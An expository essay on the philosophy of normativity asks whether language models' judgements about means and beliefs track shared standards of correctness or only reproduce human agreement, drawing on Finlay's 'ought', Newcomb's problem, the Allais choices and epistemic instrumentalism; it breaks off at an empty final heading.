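# Whether language models' judgements about means and beliefs rest on shared standards of correctness

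## What is a standard of correctness, and how does it differ from a value?

A standard of correctness is a criterion by which a judgement counts as right or wrong, whether or not anyone cares about meeting it. A value is something that a person or system cares about, or aims at, for its own sake. Either might explain a pattern in how people use the word "should". "You should not eat meat" is a moral claim. "To arrive by ten, you should take the train" is an instrumental claim, about what to do given a goal. "You should believe the climate is warming" is an epistemic claim, about what to believe given the evidence. People who strongly disagree about morals often agree about means and evidence, and that agreement might come from shared standards of correctness or from shared values. The same question arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce many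 instrumental and epistemic claims and learned to do so largely from text that people wrote.

Suppose Ana thinks it is wrong to kill animals for food, and Ben works in a slaughterhouse. Both have to be at its gates by ten, Ben for his shift and Ana for a protest, and only the train gets there in time. They will agree that anyone who wants to arrive by ten should take the train. If the station board shows that the train is not running, they will also agree that they should believe it. Neither has to change their view about killing animals to agree on these points.

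### The senses of "should"

*Priority modality* (Kaufmann 2026) sets out the standard linguistic theory of how one word can have all these uses, which the semanticist Angelika Kratzer developed. On this theory, a word such as "must" or "have to" has a single meaning with two gaps that context fills. Context fills one gap with a set of facts, which determines which courses of events are possible. It fills the other with a list of ideals, such as the provisions of a law or a person's desires or goals, which ranks those courses of events. One ranks at least as high as another if it fulfils every ideal on the list that the other fulfils. "You have to take the train" is true if you take the train in every possible course of events that no other outranks.

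For Ana and Ben, the facts include the timetable, and the list has one entry, arriving by ten. Only courses of events that include a train journey fulfil it, so those rank highest. Ana's opposition to slaughter is not on the list, because the phrase "to arrive by ten" determines what the list contains. If the sentence were a moral one, each of them would supply a different list and they would disagree. Kaufmann adds that, intuitively, what a person needs to do to reach a goal depends on how things are, not on how the person believes them to be. So Ana and Ben have little to disagree about except the timetable.

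Silk's *What Normative Terms Mean and Why It Matters for Ethical Theory* collects evidence that "should" is weaker than "must". A speaker can say "I should help the poor, but I don't have to", but cannot sensibly say the reverse. "Must" rules out every alternative, while "should" picks out the best option and allows others. Suppose that a taxi would also reach the gates by ten, at six times the fare. The traveller no longer has to take the train, and the claim that she should take it now depends on a preference for saving money. So agreement about means can rest partly on unstated values.

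Silk also points out that speakers can state what a rule requires without accepting the rule. A friend at a party can say that Bert has to be home by a certain hour and add that Bert's parents are stupid. The same remark sounds odd with "should" or "must", since speakers nearly always use these words to endorse the norm behind them. Language models often produce sentences with "should", and the word suggests endorsement whether or not anything in the model corresponds to it.

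Two further uses of "should" and "must" look epistemic but make no claim about what anyone ought to believe. "The train should be here by now" expresses an expectation about how trains normally run. A passenger can add "but it isn't" without contradiction, and a late train violates no norm. "It must be raining" uses what linguists call an epistemic modal to state what follows from the information at hand. *Modality and Language*, an encyclopedia article by Kai von Fintel, gives the case of someone who sees people come in with wet umbrellas and concludes that it has to be raining. That conclusion is about the weather, whereas "You should believe it is raining" is about a believer. If a burst pipe had soaked the umbrellas and it was not raining, the observer would still have believed what she should have on her evidence.

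### Standards and values

Belief is the clearest example of something with a standard of correctness. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) compares believing with imagining. Someone who is not head chef at a French restaurant can imagine being one without making a mistake, but if they believe it, their belief is defective. The belief is still defective even if it gives them more confidence in the kitchen and they value that confidence highly. Belief is answerable to truth in the sense that a false belief is defective. A daydream can also be compared with the facts and found false, but it is not answerable to truth because being false does not make it defective.

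A thing can be measured against a standard without being answerable to it. McPherson (2016), in *Authoritatively Normative Concepts*, gives the example of an invented norm that requires a chess player to touch her nose at every move. It is clear what would violate this norm, but violating it does not make her play chess any worse, whereas moving a knight diagonally is incorrect play. Likewise, anyone can mark a language model's output true or false, but whether the model is itself answerable to truth is a separate question. Some philosophers argue that the answer depends on its training.

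Truth is not the only standard for belief. Rowland (2022), in *The Authoritative Normativity of Fitting Attitudes*, separates the norm of believing only what is true from an evidential standard, on which DNA evidence and eyewitness testimony give a juror reason to believe that the defendant is guilty. A juror whose evidence is strong and misleading meets the evidential standard and ends up with a false belief. The epistemic "should" goes with the evidence. (Philosophers dispute whether it also depends on the believer's goals.)

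Caring about truth for its own sake is a value, and so is caring about winning arguments. Such values help explain who checks the evidence, but they do not determine which conclusion it supports. Baker describes something similar for action in *The Varieties of Normativity*. Morality forbids murder even to a person who wants nothing more than to commit one, whereas instrumental rationality requires only that a person's choices fit her aims, whatever they are. Someone who most wants to commit a murder and refrains is therefore instrumentally irrational. Ana and Ben may find each other's aims repugnant, but the same test determines whether each is right about trains.

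### Formal and robust normativity

A rule can sort acts into correct and incorrect without giving anyone a reason to obey it. In a passage that Rowland quotes from *Is General Jurisprudence Interesting?* (2019), David Enoch gives the example of a game in which nobody may step on the lines. Once somebody has set up the game, stepping between the lines is correct and stepping on them is incorrect, but a passer-by still has no evident reason to avoid the lines. Any rule that sorts acts in this way has formal normativity. Robust normativity gives a person a real reason to comply, and Enoch observes that people who call morality normative seem to want more than the formal kind. Finlay (2019) records in *Defining Normativity* that other philosophers call the robust kind "genuine", "true" or "authoritative".

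McPherson and Baker both deny that robust norms are just the categorical ones, those that apply to someone whatever their goals are. McPherson, following Philippa Foot, notes that etiquette is categorical, because rude behaviour stays rude even when the offender does not care. Yet etiquette does not seem to have the authority that people claim for morality. Baker says the same of the rules of chess. McPherson also points to philosophers in the tradition of David Hume, who hold that all real reasons depend on a person's desires. If "robust" simply meant "categorical", their view would be a plain confusion, which McPherson finds hard to believe.

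Rowland counts morality, prudence and the evidential standard for belief as robust, or genuinely normative; law and aesthetics as contested; and codes such as the rule against "snitching" to the police as merely formal. Most philosophers would probably say something similar when first asked. This sorting relies on intuition, and Rowland explains it by appealing to value. On that account, the standard for an attitude is genuinely normative if having the attitude is sometimes better, for its own sake, than lacking it. The standard for belief has authority because understanding the world is good in itself, but a person who isn't bored by boring things has missed nothing, because being bored is never good in itself. Value would then explain why a standard matters, but whether a belief meets the standard would still depend on the evidence.

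Finlay thinks formal and robust judgements are about the same sort of fact, namely what makes some outcome more likely or what conforms to some rule. They differ in the judge's attitude, because a judgement is robust when the judge wants the outcome or accepts the rule as a guide. Someone trapped in a burning hotel who wants to live and thinks "I ought to jump" makes a robust judgement. So does a committed mafioso who judges what he owes the family. Baker goes further and gives reasons to doubt that there is any authoritative normativity, though he says they do not wholly convince him.

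The dispute is almost entirely about the robust kind, so we can ask whether a model's judgements about trains or evidence meet a formal standard without first deciding whether anybody has a real reason to meet it. But formal standards are easy to devise. "Give the answer that most people would give" is one, and a model could meet it perfectly while getting a great deal wrong. We therefore need to ask which standard a model's answers meet, not just whether they meet one, and the natural place to begin is with what the model's makers reward.

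### How developers make a language model

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They split an enormous quantity of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the token that actually came next would get a higher probability. The result is called a pre-trained model. Hofweber and colleagues stress that the target at this stage is the distribution of words in the training text, and that training does not reward truth for its own sake. If most writers in the data repeat that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a model does well by giving that continuation a high probability. They allow that a model might build an internal picture of the world to help it predict, but argue that a false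 and simpler picture would still be good enough if it predicted the text.

The next stage is training on human ratings. People rate the model's answers, and developers use the ratings to train a second model, the reward model, which estimates how highly people would rate a new answer. They then adjust the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Hofweber and colleagues note that raters can reward an answer for being truthful, as well as for being helpful, concise or elegant. Truth therefore affects training at this stage, but only as far as raters can recognise it, because a false answer that a rater takes to be true is rewarded as much as a true one.

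Developers also train models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results or programming tasks that come with tests, and reward the answers that pass. The scoring doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so a wrong answer gets no reward even if most people would give it. People still write the problems and the tests, and if a test is faulty, faulty work gets rewarded. The method also works only for some judgements. Running a piece of code shows whether it was a good means to the programmer's goal, but a jury has no comparable test for how far to believe a witness.

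A fine-tuned model is a model trained on ratings, checked answers, or both. Each kind of training may influence how it answers an instrumental or epistemic question, but we can't tell how much from the answer alone.

### Why the human case does not settle the model's

People like Ana and Ben may agree because they are following the same standard, or because they happen to care about the same things, such as punctuality, cheap fares and not being deceived. A language model may agree with them because it is tracking a standard, which means that its judgements follow what the standard requires, including on questions that most people get wrong or nobody has answered yet. Or it may be reproducing agreement, which means that it gives the judgements that people in the training data, or the raters, tend to give, whether or not they are correct.

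Suppose human agreement rests entirely on shared standards, and people say "take the train" because they have read the timetable and reasoned correctly from it. A model could still say it only because people tend to write that after such a question. Hofweber and colleagues point out that a reader can learn a good deal from a dictionary, and a walker can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, though neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. In much the same way, a model's output could be correct because it reflects correct human answers.

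Even if people agree only because they share values, a model might do more than reproduce their agreement. A model trained on many thousands of checked programming tasks might follow a standard for what makes a program work, and might answer correctly where most programmers make mistakes. On everyday questions, where the common answer is also correct, a model that follows the standard and one that reproduces agreement will give the same answer.

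## What makes a claim about means to a goal correct?

On the simplest account, a claim about means is true or false depending on ordinary facts about what brings the goal about. *Normativity, Necessity and Tense* defends this view for claims about what someone must do. In its chess example, "In order to avoid checkmate, Rachel must move her rook" means that she cannot avoid checkmate without moving it. Anyone who knows the rules and can see the board can check this, including an opponent who hopes she won't move the rook.

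Outside board games, there are usually several means that might work, some more likely to than others. Suppose Ana, the protester, and Ben, the slaughterhouse worker, can now reach the gates in three ways. The train gets there by ten on 90% of mornings, the car on 80% and the bus on 60%. If arriving by ten is all that matters, they should take the train. They don't have to take it, because the car or the bus might also get them there in time. Someone who tells them the bus is the best way to arrive by ten is wrong, whether or not he cares when they arrive.

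### A second goal

Suppose Ana and Ben also want to save money. The train costs £30, driving costs £15 and the bus costs £5. Facts about trains, roads and buses don't determine how much a better chance of arriving on time is worth. Ben loses £100 in wages if he is late and does not otherwise mind, so arriving on time is worth £100 to him. Ana would pay £200 to be there when the protest starts. The usual way to combine the two goals is to calculate each option's expected value by multiplying the value of arriving on time by its probability and subtracting the cost.

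| | Chance of arriving by ten | Cost | Expected value for Ana | Expected value for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 0.9 | £30 | £150 | £60 |
| Car | 0.8 | £15 | £145 | £65 |
| Bus | 0.6 | £5 | £115 | £55 |

Ana should take the train and Ben should drive. The train raises the chance of arriving on time by ten percentage points and costs £15 more than the car, so it is the better choice only for someone who values arriving on time at more than £150. The bus is best for anyone who values it at less than £50. Ana and Ben can agree on the chances, the costs and the arithmetic and still reach different answers without either making a mistake.

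### Finlay's account of "ought"

Stephen Finlay develops the simplest account into a theory of "ought", the word philosophers tend to use for "should". In a prediction, "It ought to rain tomorrow" means roughly that rain is more likely than no rain. In *Oughts and ends*, Finlay (2008) argues that the instrumental "ought" is the same word with a goal added to the background facts. Let *e* be the goal, *p* the action and *C* the circumstances. In order that *e*, it ought to be the case that *p*, if *p* is "more likely, given circumstances C including its being the case that e", than any relevant alternative.

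This looks back to front. Ben wants to know how likely he is to arrive if he takes the train, whereas the definition asks how likely he is to have taken the train if he arrives. Suppose he takes the bus on nine mornings in ten and the train or the car equally often on the rest. He will have come by bus on about 86% of the mornings when he arrives by ten, so the definition seems to tell him to take the bus just because he usually does. Finlay solves this by leaving out of *C* any information about which option the person is likely to choose. Each of the three options then starts with a probability of one third, and the goal changes the probabilities as follows:

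- P(train, given arrival) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 0.39
- P(car, given arrival) = 0.8 / 2.3 ≈ 0.35
- P(bus, given arrival) = 0.6 / 2.3 ≈ 0.26

If every option is equally likely to be chosen at the outset, the option most likely to have been chosen, given success, is the one most likely to succeed. *'Ought': OUT OF ORDER* defends this starting assumption by pointing out that people who are deciding what to do treat every option as open to them and ignore evidence about which one they will choose. The paper also shows how the account separates "ought" from "must". Theseus has to reach the minotaur before it kills his compatriots, and three doors give him chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0 of doing so. To save them, he ought to take the first door, but he could take the second, and he must take one of those two.

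On this account, someone can make a true claim about how to reach a goal without approving of the goal. Finlay's example is that someone who wants to murder without detection ought to use poison. Even a person horrified by murder can accept that claim. Unstated values can still matter, as in the taxi example. The surest way for a fugitive to evade arrest might be to kill himself, but nobody would conclude that he ought to. Finlay says that speakers have a fuller goal in mind, such as evading arrest unharmed, or have already excluded self-destructive options from the comparison.

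The probabilities also depend on what information goes into *C*. In a much-discussed case, a flood threatens ten miners who are all in one of two shafts, and the rescuers don't know which. If they block the right shaft, all ten survive, and if they block the wrong one, all ten drown. If they block neither, nine are certain to survive. Most people judge that the rescuers ought to block neither. If they learn that the miners are in shaft A, they ought to block shaft A, although nothing in the mine has changed. The exact goal also matters. Finlay points out that if the goal is to save all ten, blocking neither shaft is the only option sure to fail. A claim about means is therefore correct relative to a body of information as well as a goal, and two advisers who know different things can both be right.

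The main objection concerns things that people ought to do for their own sake. Finlay wants his definition to cover every "ought", including moral ones, and here the action and the goal are the same. "Max ought to live morally" then means that Max is most likely to live morally given that he lives morally, which is trivially true. Chrisman, in *Confusion of Tongues*, a review of Finlay's 2014 book of that name, replies that "Max ought to count blades of grass for its own sake" would be true in the same way. Finlay answers that people use such sentences to demand that others share a concern, and that they can do this with a tautology, much as they can make a point by saying "a fact is a fact". Anyone who rejects the claim about grass would then be rejecting a preference. Chrisman is not sure that this works. The objection is serious for a theory of morality, but it barely weakens the account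 of claims about trains, where the means and the goal differ.

A problem closer to the case of Ana and Ben is that goals differ in importance, and importance is not a probability. Finlay gives the example of someone who can either attend her daughter's wedding or watch a football match. She ought to go to the wedding because it matters more, however likely she is to get to the match. *Weight for Stephen Finlay* (2013) argues that his theory fits badly with any account of the weight of reasons on which "she ought to go" entails that the balance of reasons favours going, although it allows that this may be an acceptable consequence.

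In his 2008 paper, Finlay suggests that when people have several goals, they are judging what to do in order to maximise expected value, as in the table above. That doesn't explain where Ana's £200 comes from. He thinks people compare two goals in the light of some other goal, such as having the fewest regrets. In an extreme case there is no other goal. Cepheus, a king in Greek myth, has to sacrifice either his kingdom or his daughter, and we can imagine that he cares about nothing else. Finlay holds that there is then no answer to what Cepheus ought to do, and Cepheus just has to decide. Finlay acknowledges that others may find this hard to accept, but it fits well with the simplest account, on which the facts determine which means serve which goal and no further fact ranks the goals.

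Chrisman also questions whether the probabilities are plain facts. Some philosophers define the probability of an event as the credence (strength of belief, from 0 to 1) that someone ought to have in it. If they are right, Finlay has defined one "ought" in terms of another, and the claim about the train depends partly on an epistemic standard. Finlay rejects this view of probability because he thinks it gets the order of explanation backwards. The two views will give much the same number for a train with a long record of punctuality, but they could differ for a journey that nobody has made before.

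### Bad goals and the norm of taking the means

A claim about the means to a goal does not tell anyone to pursue the goal. But most people also accept a norm that a person who has a goal should take the means to it, and this norm creates a problem. Suppose that Max is trying to evade arrest, and that if he is trying to evade arrest, he ought to mingle with the crowd. It seems to follow that he ought to mingle with the crowd, yet perhaps he ought to give himself up. Finlay notes that the same reasoning would justify people in poisoning their children or gambling away everything they own, provided that they intended to. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping problem, because the goal seems to justify itself, or the detaching problem, because the reasoning separates the "ought" from the condition about the goal.

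Finlay's solution is to keep the goal in the conclusion, so that Max ought, in order to evade arrest, to mingle with the crowd. It can also be true that he ought, in order to do his duty, to stay where he is. *Why 'Ought' Detaches* instead uses the standard linguistic theory, on which context determines how to read each "ought". If context supplies the goal of escape throughout, the conclusion can follow, and someone who accepts it need not endorse anything Max does.

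John Broome's reply, which Finlay summarises, changes the norm itself. The troublesome version can be written like this:

- If you intend the goal, then you ought to take the means.

Broome puts the "ought" in front of the whole conditional:

- You ought to make it the case that (if you intend the goal, you take the means).

This version of the norm forbids only intending to escape while refusing the necessary means. Max can comply by mingling with the crowd or by giving up the attempt, so his intention to evade arrest does not imply that he ought to mingle with the crowd. Philosophers call this the wide-scope reading because the "ought" covers the whole conditional.

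The wide-scope norm avoids bootstrapping, but Finlay, following Mark Schroeder, observes that a person can also comply with it by making the means useless. If Max scared the crowd away, mingling with it would no longer help him escape, so he would satisfy the norm without getting any closer to escaping. Finlay also objects that the wide-scope reading weakens what people say. Someone who tells Max that he ought to mingle with the crowd if he wants to escape is recommending that he mingle, and hasn't mentioned giving up on escape.

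Christine Korsgaard argued in 1997 that the instrumental norm cannot hold without other norms. Suppose Ben says that his goal is to arrive by ten, knows that he has to leave the house to do it, and stays in bed. If a person's goal is whatever he pursues, then arriving by ten was never Ben's goal, and he has not broken the norm. Nobody could break the norm on this definition, so it could not guide anyone. Korsgaard concluded that to have a goal, a person must commit himself to it as something he has reason to pursue, so there must already be norms about which goals to adopt. Finlay groups her with philosophers who hold that "if you want this, you ought to do that" is true only when the person ought to have the goal.

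Her argument shows that a goal can't be the same as what a person ends up doing. It is less clear that the difference has to come from a norm. Ben might have formed a plan the night before, set his alarm and told his employer he was coming. A plan is a psychological state that can exist even if he fails to act on it. He could then break the norm without having had any good reason for the plan. Finlay adds that requiring a worthy goal before making claims about means is too restrictive. People can agree that Max ought to face justice and still discuss what he ought to do in order to evade arrest, and one answer can be better than another.

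Much of this dispute comes from the difference between formal and robust normativity. Korsgaard was asking what gives the instrumental norm authority over a person. Even if the norm has no authority without good goals, it is still correct that the train is the most reliable way to arrive by ten.

### Newcomb's problem

People can share a goal, agree on all the relevant numbers and still disagree about which option serves the goal best. The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A player sees a clear box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She can take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday a predictor predicted her choice. He is correct for 90% of the players who take only the opaque box and 90% of those who take both. He put $1 million in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take it alone, and left it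 empty if he predicted that she would take both. She knows all this and wants as much money as possible.

| | He predicted one box | He predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory weights each payoff by its probability given the choice. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there:

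- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So she should take one box, and the answer is the same for any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

Causal decision theory counts only what the choice can bring about. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and nothing she does now can change that. Let *q* be her credence that the million is there:

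- One box: $1,000,000 × *q*
- Both boxes: $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is, so she should take both. A friend who could see into the opaque box would give her the same advice whatever it contained.

Defenders of taking one box point out that people who do so usually leave with a million, while people who take both usually leave with a thousand. Defenders of taking both reply that the predictor has rewarded a certain kind of person, and that those who found the opaque box empty never had a chance of the million. They also offer a medical example in which a gene causes both lung disease and a liking for cigarettes, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking would then be evidence of the disease, so evidential theory seems to advise against it, although giving it up would protect nobody. Evidential theorists answer that a smoker who notices her own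 craving already has the evidence, so lighting the cigarette gives her no more. This seems a good answer for smokers who know their own cravings, but it doesn't clearly apply to Newcomb's player, who may have no such sign of what the predictor saw in her.

Finlay's definition doesn't settle the matter either. If each choice starts with a probability of one half, the probability that the player took one box, given that she gets the million, is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. So she ought to take one box in order to get the million. But Finlay also says that *C* includes the circumstances just before the action, which include the contents of the box. Once we hold those contents fixed, neither choice makes the million more likely. He considers adding a condition that the goal must come about partly because of the action, which would favour the causal answer, but thinks that people normally understand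 this from the conversation, so the definition needn't state it. They do understand it when they talk about catching a train, because nobody supposes that catching a train is merely a sign of arriving.

### The Allais choices

People who want the same thing can also choose differently because their attitudes to risk differ. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that are easiest to follow as a lottery with 100 tickets. People choose first between A and B, then between C and D, knowing that they will draw one ticket at random.

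| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B because they don't want to risk a certain million, and D over C because both are long shots and D pays far more. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, forbids this pair of choices. It allows each person to put any value, or utility, on each amount of money, and then requires them to choose the option with the highest probability-weighted sum. Write u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of one and five million dollars, and let the utility of nothing be zero. Then:

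- A over B requires u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1), so 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5)
- D over C requires 0.10 u(5) > 0.11 u(1)

No utilities satisfy both, so a dislike of risk that comes only from valuing each extra dollar less cannot explain the choices.

The theory's defenders point to the last column of the table. A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D, so those tickets should make no difference. On the remaining eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D. This is the independence principle. Leonard Savage, who helped to found the theory, reported that he had at first made the common choices himself, and that he changed his mind about C and D after setting them out in this way. (Psychologists have also tested whether other people accept the principle.)

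A further argument comes from choices made in stages. Suppose the chooser learns that her ticket is one of the first eleven and can then choose again. In both cases she faces the same options, a million for certain or a ten-in-eleven chance of five million. If she prefers the certain million, she will regret having chosen D, and if she prefers the gamble, she will regret having chosen A.

Critics reply that the table hides what matters to the cautious chooser. The certainty of A is a feature of the whole row, and it disappears when we compare one column at a time. She could also choose a whole plan in advance and stick to it. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that permits the common choices by giving extra weight to bad outcomes. In a simple version, we start from the worst outcome and add each improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that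 well. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, one million and five million, this gives:

- A = 1
- B = 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- C = 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- D = 0.10² × 2 = 0.0200

A now beats B and D beats C. With the same weighting, the train would be worth 0.9² × £100 − £30 = £51 to Ben and the car 0.8² × £100 − £15 = £49, so he should take the train instead of the car, even though the timetable, the prices and his wages haven't changed.

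### Fact, standard and value

In Ana and Ben's case, the facts are the chances of arriving and the costs of travelling. Their values are what they want and how much each thing matters to them. The standard is the rule that determines which option is correct, given the facts and their values. When there is one goal, the rule is to choose the means most likely to achieve it. When there are several, the usual rule is to maximise expected value.

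Finlay distinguishes what a judgement describes from the judge's attitude, and he takes this further in *Beyond Normativity* (2024). The distinction works well for the train. Ana and a police officer who wants to stop the protest can both judge that the train is her surest way to arrive by ten, but only Ana will have a motive to catch it. Newcomb's problem is harder to divide into fact and value. Two players can both want the money and agree about the predictor and the boxes, but still disagree about what to do. A follower of Finlay could say that they are making different claims, both true, each relative to its own *C*. The player would still need some way to choose between the claims, and neither her goal nor the agreed facts provide one.

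The Allais choices leave it unclear whether the standard of correctness determines how cautious someone should be, or whether that depends on the person's values. On expected utility theory, someone who chooses A and D has made a mistake. On Buchak's theory, people may reasonably differ in how cautious they are, just as Ana and Ben differ over how much arriving on time matters.

All these theories agree about simple cases. If there is only one goal, and the choice matters only through what it causes, each theory recommends the means most likely to succeed. People with very different values can therefore agree about the train because they know the same facts and apply a rule that nobody disputes. That would not explain agreement about Newcomb's problem. Anyone with the timetable can mark "take the train" right or wrong, but marking an answer to Newcomb's problem requires choosing a decision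 theory first. This is true whether the answer comes from a person or from one of the language models that researchers have tested on such questions.

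## What makes a claim about what to believe correct?

A claim about means is correct relative to a goal and a body of information. The simplest way to extend this to belief is epistemic instrumentalism, which treats believing as one more means to a goal. On this view, when the station board shows that the train is not running, Ana and Ben should believe it because doing so serves some goal of theirs, such as finding another way to the gates. If this view is right, people agree about what to believe for much the same reasons that they agree about means. Its critics hold that evidence can make a belief correct for someone even if the belief serves none of their goals.

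Côté-Bouchard, in *Two Types of Epistemic Instrumentalism*, separates two claims that are often both called epistemic instrumentalism. The first is that epistemic norms require people to take the means to epistemic ends, such as believing truths and avoiding falsehoods. The second is that people should comply with epistemic norms because doing so serves their ends, whatever those are. A person can accept either claim without the other. She might think that the norm is simply "follow the evidence", with no mention of goals, and that she has reason to obey it because she wants to be a famous scientist. Or she might think that the norm is to take the means to true belief, and that her reason to obey it is moral. The first claim could be true of a merely formal standard, while the second is meant to explain robust normativity.

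### The case for instrumentalism

Richard Foley's 1987 account of rational belief includes the goal of truth. Carter quotes his definition in *Epistemic Normativity is not Independent of our Goals*, and it has three parts. The believer has the goal of now believing truths and not believing falsehoods. She has an argument for the belief that she would, on reflection, consider likely enough to preserve truth. Reflection would also give her no reason to suspect the argument's premises. Ana's belief that the train is not running meets the definition if she would trust an argument from what the board shows. The definition also explains why comfort is the wrong sort of support for a belief, since being comforting doesn't make a belief more likely to be true.

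Someone who lacked the goal of truth would escape Foley's norm. Hilary Kornblith's argument of 1993 is meant to leave nobody out. McGrath, in *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity*, reconstructs it roughly as follows:

- Anyone who has desires, and who uses beliefs to weigh costs and benefits, has a practical reason to want beliefs that help to fulfil those desires.
- True beliefs help to fulfil desires, whatever the desires are.
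- So everyone who has desires has a practical reason to want true beliefs, and to form beliefs in ways that tend to produce them.

Ben wants his wages and Ana wants to protest, but both need to know whether the train is running. They also need to be right about many other things, because the beliefs that guide a choice depend on many others. This argument applies the same standard to everyone, whatever they want, and relies only on the familiar idea that a desire gives a person reason to do what would satisfy it.

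McGrath thinks Kornblith has shown that we have a reason to want true beliefs, but not that we have more reason to want them than anything else. A person might do better with a mixture of accurate beliefs about oncoming cars, steep drops and toasters, and convenient ones about her own popularity or her neighbours' politics. Whether anyone could manage this is an empirical question, since the habit of believing pleasant things about her popularity may spread to other subjects.

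### Unicycles in Mexico City

In 2003, Thomas Kelly objected that what a person has reason to believe does not vary with her goals in the way instrumentalism implies. Worsnip develops this objection with an example in *Epistemic Normativity is Independent of Our Goals*. Suppose someone with no interest in unicycles comes across strong evidence, perhaps a careful census, that there are 5,327 of them in Mexico City. She now has a strong reason to believe it, and Worsnip asks which of her goals could explain that reason.

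Most people want the truth only about particular matters. Anyone with a general goal of believing truths would have reason to go out and count unicycles, and nobody thinks they have such a reason. A person might want to find out particular things, such as when the café opens, but the number of unicycles is not one of them. Her practical goals, such as getting a coffee, don't depend on that number either.

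Practical goals can give reasons both for and against the same belief, which creates a further difficulty. Worsnip imagines getting good evidence that he may soon lose his job. Believing this would help him to look for another in time, but would also set off his anxiety disorder. If all reasons for belief come from practical goals, these two considerations are of the same kind and have to be weighed against each other. Yet there is an ordinary sense of "should" in which the evidence settles what he should believe and the anxiety is irrelevant.

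In other cases a belief frustrates a goal. Hannon and Woodard, in *The Construction of Epistemic Normativity*, describe a man who has missed the last episode of his favourite series and badly wants not to know how it ends. A colleague shouts that his favourite character has died. He would much prefer not to believe it, but it would be strange to say that he has been given no reason to believe it. An instrumentalist can insist that he has none, but she would then have to say that a mother with plain evidence of her son's guilt has no reason to believe he is guilty if she has much to gain from believing he is innocent.

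### Three instrumentalist replies

One reply is that following the evidence is a rule that generally serves our goals, so we have reason to follow it every time, including about unicycles. Worsnip answers that if all that matters is achieving our goals, a rule's general usefulness gives us no reason to follow it when it clearly won't help. Hannon and Woodard compare following the rule in such cases to following a map that you reasonably believe will lead you astray, just because it is usually reliable.

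McGrath adds that reasons which come from a general policy are too weak. His policy of wearing a seatbelt in a moving car gives him some reason to wear one while he moves his car from the driveway to a quiet street, but if the belt were uncomfortable, the discomfort might outweigh that reason. By contrast, someone who thinks his cat is outside and then sees it asleep on a bookshelf has an overwhelming reason to change his mind. If asked for the reason, he would point to the cat, and it would be peculiar for him to cite the benefits of following evidence in general.

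Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen suggested in 2018 that evidence permits belief without requiring it. Anyone who has evidence that grass is green also has evidence that either grass is green or the moon is made of paper, but nobody is at fault for never having thought about the second claim. If reasons help to make something required, then evidence is not normally a reason for belief. The instrumentalist would then have nothing to explain in the unicycle case.

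Worsnip replies that some reasons permit a choice without requiring it. Someone may have good reasons to become an artist and good reasons to become a doctor without being required to choose either. He also points out that someone who has never considered whether the moon is made of paper has no attitude to the claim, whereas someone who has just read the unicycle census and is asking herself whether the figure is right can only believe it, disbelieve it or suspend judgement. If the evidence for the figure is decisive, belief is the only permissible option, so it is required. This second answer seems to me the stronger one, because it doesn't depend on how we define a reason.

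The most careful reply treats talk of epistemic reasons as hypothetical. Saying that someone has an epistemic reason to believe the unicycle figure means that she would have a robust reason to believe it if she had the goal of believing the truth about the matter. If she lacks that goal, she has an epistemic reason but no robust one. Worsnip calls this perhaps the best version of instrumentalism, but he objects that we could define a "counter-epistemic" reason in the same way, by assuming a goal of believing falsehoods. The census would then give her a counter-epistemic reason to reject the figure, and the theory doesn't explain why ignoring her epistemic reasons is any worse than ignoring her counter-epistemic ones.

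This objection applies only to robust normativity. On the hypothetical view, there is still a correct answer to what she should believe, given the goal of truth.

### The 2+2=5 bargain

Instrumentalism also seems to approve of some beliefs that no evidence supports. Worsnip imagines an angel who tells someone that if she believes that 2+2=5, she will gain the power to discern the truth about everything else. Believing it would serve almost any goal she could have, including the goal of believing truths, so it may well make sense for her to try. But Worsnip says that the belief itself would still be irrational, even though it would help her gain many true ones.

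In *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, Selim Berker argues that theories that derive what people should believe from the value of true belief tend to allow implausible trade-offs between beliefs. Ethical theories that explain what is right in terms of what is good often have the same problem with actions.

Foley tried to avoid the problem by limiting the goal to believing truths *now*, so true beliefs acquired later don't count. Worsnip finds this ad hoc, because people who want to know something are usually willing to spend time finding out. The restriction would also fail if the angel supplied the other true beliefs at the same instant.

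A better defence gives each question its own goal. McGrath discusses a version by Steglich-Petersen and Mattias Skipper, on which a reason to believe something comes from a reason to have a true belief about that matter. Believing that 2+2=5 would not give her a true belief about 2+2, so on this version the bargain gives her no epistemic reason to believe it. But the strength of a reason then depends partly on how much the answer matters. Suppose, for simplicity, that we multiply importance by the probability that the belief is true. Someone who gives a question an importance of 9 and has evidence that makes the answer 60% likely gets a reason of strength 5.4, and so does someone who gives it an importance of 6 and has evidence that makes it 90% likely. McGrath thinks that the person with the better evidence plainly has the stronger reason to believe.

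### Fitting beliefs

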